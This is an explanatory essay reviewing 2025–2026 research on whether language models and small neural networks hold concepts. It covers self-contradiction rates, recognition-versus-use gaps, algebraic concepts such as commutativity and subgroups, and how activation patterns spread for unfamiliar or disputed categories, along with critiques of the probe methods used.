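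Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each one fitted. On average, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A model with a stable but mistaken concept would accept its own bad examples, so frequent conflict suggests that the model doesn't use the concept reliably. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

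DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, disagreed with itself only 2% of the time but failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may have failed because it consistently applied a partial concept, or because it had difficulty with the extra conditions. These experiments all measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether a unit for the concept was active when the model went wrong.

### Evidence from 2026

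The failure rates come from outdated models, so they are a poor guide to current ones. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They measured whether a model accepts its own output, not whether it can apply what it defines. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for a valid example and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one.

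If chance is one half, as for a yes-or-no judgement, the models contradicted themselves in about 5.5% and 16.5% of cases. The average is 11%, the same as in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the concepts came from different sources and the ten models included the old GPT-4o, but it provides no evidence that self-contradiction had disappeared.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found, however, that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. This pattern held across models but not across concepts within one model. A model can apply a wrong concept consistently, and it can also appear consistent because it tends to approve whatever it reads.

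Other work finds large gaps between recognition and use. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what characters in short stories believed or knew 99.4% of the time, but it was right only 27.5% of the time on questions about how they would behave and how to judge that behaviour. On another set of stories the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, so their size depends heavily on the test. The paper compares methods for narrowing the gap, including putting answered examples in the prompt, and reports that part of it can be closed. Where such examples help, the model must already have had some of the ability, because the examples don't change its weights.

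*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a similar pattern for abstract concepts in 21 models. When the models freely listed properties of a concept, their lists correlated with people's at 0.38 or less, while lists from different groups of people correlated above 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked to rate how strongly a concept relates to dimensions such as the senses or social life. The paper also identifies learned features connected to these dimensions. This is consistent with the models having a representation that they don't use spontaneously, although listing different properties from a person isn't necessarily an error.

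*Agentic Large Language Models* proposes altering a model's representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, in which players must reason about what others know, to see whether the model's moves change. This experiment would test a unit and the model's use of it together, without asking the model about beliefs.

### Concepts that are never labels

In all of these experiments, the network had met words for the concept or had learned labels that depend on it. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, removed this complication. They trained small networks on group operations, which combine two elements of a set into a third under certain rules. Addition modulo 100 is an example, with 60 + 50 = 10. The networks received pairs of elements and learned only to give the result. The researchers then looked for three concepts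 that no label mentions:

- Commutativity: the order doesn't matter, so 3 + 5 = 5 + 3.
- The identity: one element changes nothing, as in 7 + 0 = 7.
- Subgroups: some smaller sets are closed under the operation. Adding two even numbers, for example, always gives an even number.

The experiments used three kinds of evidence: changes in performance during training, performance on elements that never appeared in training, and the structure of the network's internal activity.

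| Concept | During training | On unseen elements | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | some evidence | some evidence | some evidence |
| Identity | none | none | not tested |
| Subgroups | none | not tested | evidence in some runs |

A network that has learned every sum will give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 even if it has only memorised a table. Kvinge and colleagues therefore compared such swapped pairs with other pairs that have the same result, such as 3 + 5 and 1 + 7. During training, the networks' answers came to agree sooner for swapped pairs than for the others, and their internal activity was more similar. When a sum included a number missing from the training data, the answers to the two orders agreed more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses, but further training didn't improve the agreement.

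This may come partly from the design of the transformer, which represents a number almost the same way whether it comes first or second. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but that it isn't robust. In the previous section's terms, this would be a partial concept, one that fails when combined with a new element.

For the identity, accuracy on sums with 0 rose no faster than accuracy on other sums, and no network could reliably add 0 to a number that was missing from its training data. The second result is only limited evidence that the networks lacked the concept. A network receives 37 as one arbitrary code and must output it as another, and it can learn how the two correspond only from sums that contain 37. Even with a perfect rule for copying the other number, it would have no way to determine the correct output unless it used the same weights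 for both codes. The researchers also had no test for the identity inside the network, so their failure to find it is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

Learning it also brings little reward, because in addition modulo 100 only 199 of the 10,000 possible sums contain a 0, while commutativity applies to all of them.

The evidence for subgroups comes from linear probes that detected whether both elements of a pair belonged to a subgroup. These probes were generally much more accurate than control probes trained on random sets of the same size, especially in later layers. But this control does not rule out that the layer only holds a copy of the output. If a sum modulo 100 is odd, the two numbers can't both be even, whereas the sum reveals almost nothing about membership in a random set. Suppose half the test pairs consist of two even numbers, and the rest are split equally among the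 other three combinations of odd and even. A probe that knew only whether the sum was even would be right about every pair of even numbers and two-thirds of the others, or 83% overall. Only accuracy above 83% would show that the layer keeps information about the subgroup that cannot be inferred from the answer.

The results also varied between runs. Some networks gave accurate answers even though their subgroup probes were about as accurate as guessing, so correct answers don't guarantee this structure. For one group, the subgroup was readable in networks that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the operation, but not in those that took 20 to 50. The researchers didn't intervene on the directions they found, so the experiments don't show whether the networks use them.

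### Unfamiliar and disputed concepts

A concept should also apply to cases outside its owner's usual experience. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured how similar a network's activity is for different examples of one concept. They used two image classifiers and recorded the layer just before the final answer. For each concept they averaged the activity over 100 images and rescaled it to add up to 1, which gives a typical pattern Q. They rescaled the activity for a single image in the same way to give P, and compared the two:

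D = Σ P(k) log (P(k) / Q(k))

The sum runs over the neurons k, and D is 0 if the patterns match. For two neurons with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), D is about 0.51.

Images of cats, dogs and cars, which the networks had learned to label, stayed close to the typical pattern for their class. Microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a decorative art from South Asia, varied much more. The networks also gave these unfamiliar concepts a wider range of labels, with the five most common covering only 37–63% of the images, compared with 89–99% for each familiar concept.

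A lack of concepts is hard to distinguish from a lack of labels here. Training pushes cat images together in this layer because the next step has to give them similar labels, but no label pushed rangoli images together. The rangoli images may also be more varied. Ponde and colleagues point out that the networks may still extract useful features from them. The measure describes a whole layer, so a single unit could respond to every rangoli without making the overall patterns much more alike.

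The same limitation matters more for their results on language. In two language models, they divided the average distance between sentences from different classes by the average distance within a class. The ratio was about 1.4 to 1.5 for computer science and Shakespeare, but 1.012 for tweets with and without hate speech. Asking the models to classify the tweets didn't restore the separation. Ponde and colleagues suggest that separation weakens as concepts become harder for people to tell apart, but in BERT the ratio was slightly higher for two branches of computer science than for computer science and Shakespeare.

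The ratio can be near 1 even when a layer represents the classes clearly. Suppose a layer's activity within each class varies independently along 1,000 directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the two class means differ by 4 along one of them. A probe on that direction would be right about 98% of the time, but the average squared distance would be 2,000 within a class and 2,016 between classes, a ratio of 1.008.

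The labels may also be part of the problem. One tweet in the hate speech class reads "Worship of dictator trump", which many people would call an insult rather than hate speech. If the labels don't follow a clear property, a model could have a concept of hate speech and still not separate the two classes. A probe trained on examples that people agree about would better test whether the model has the concept.
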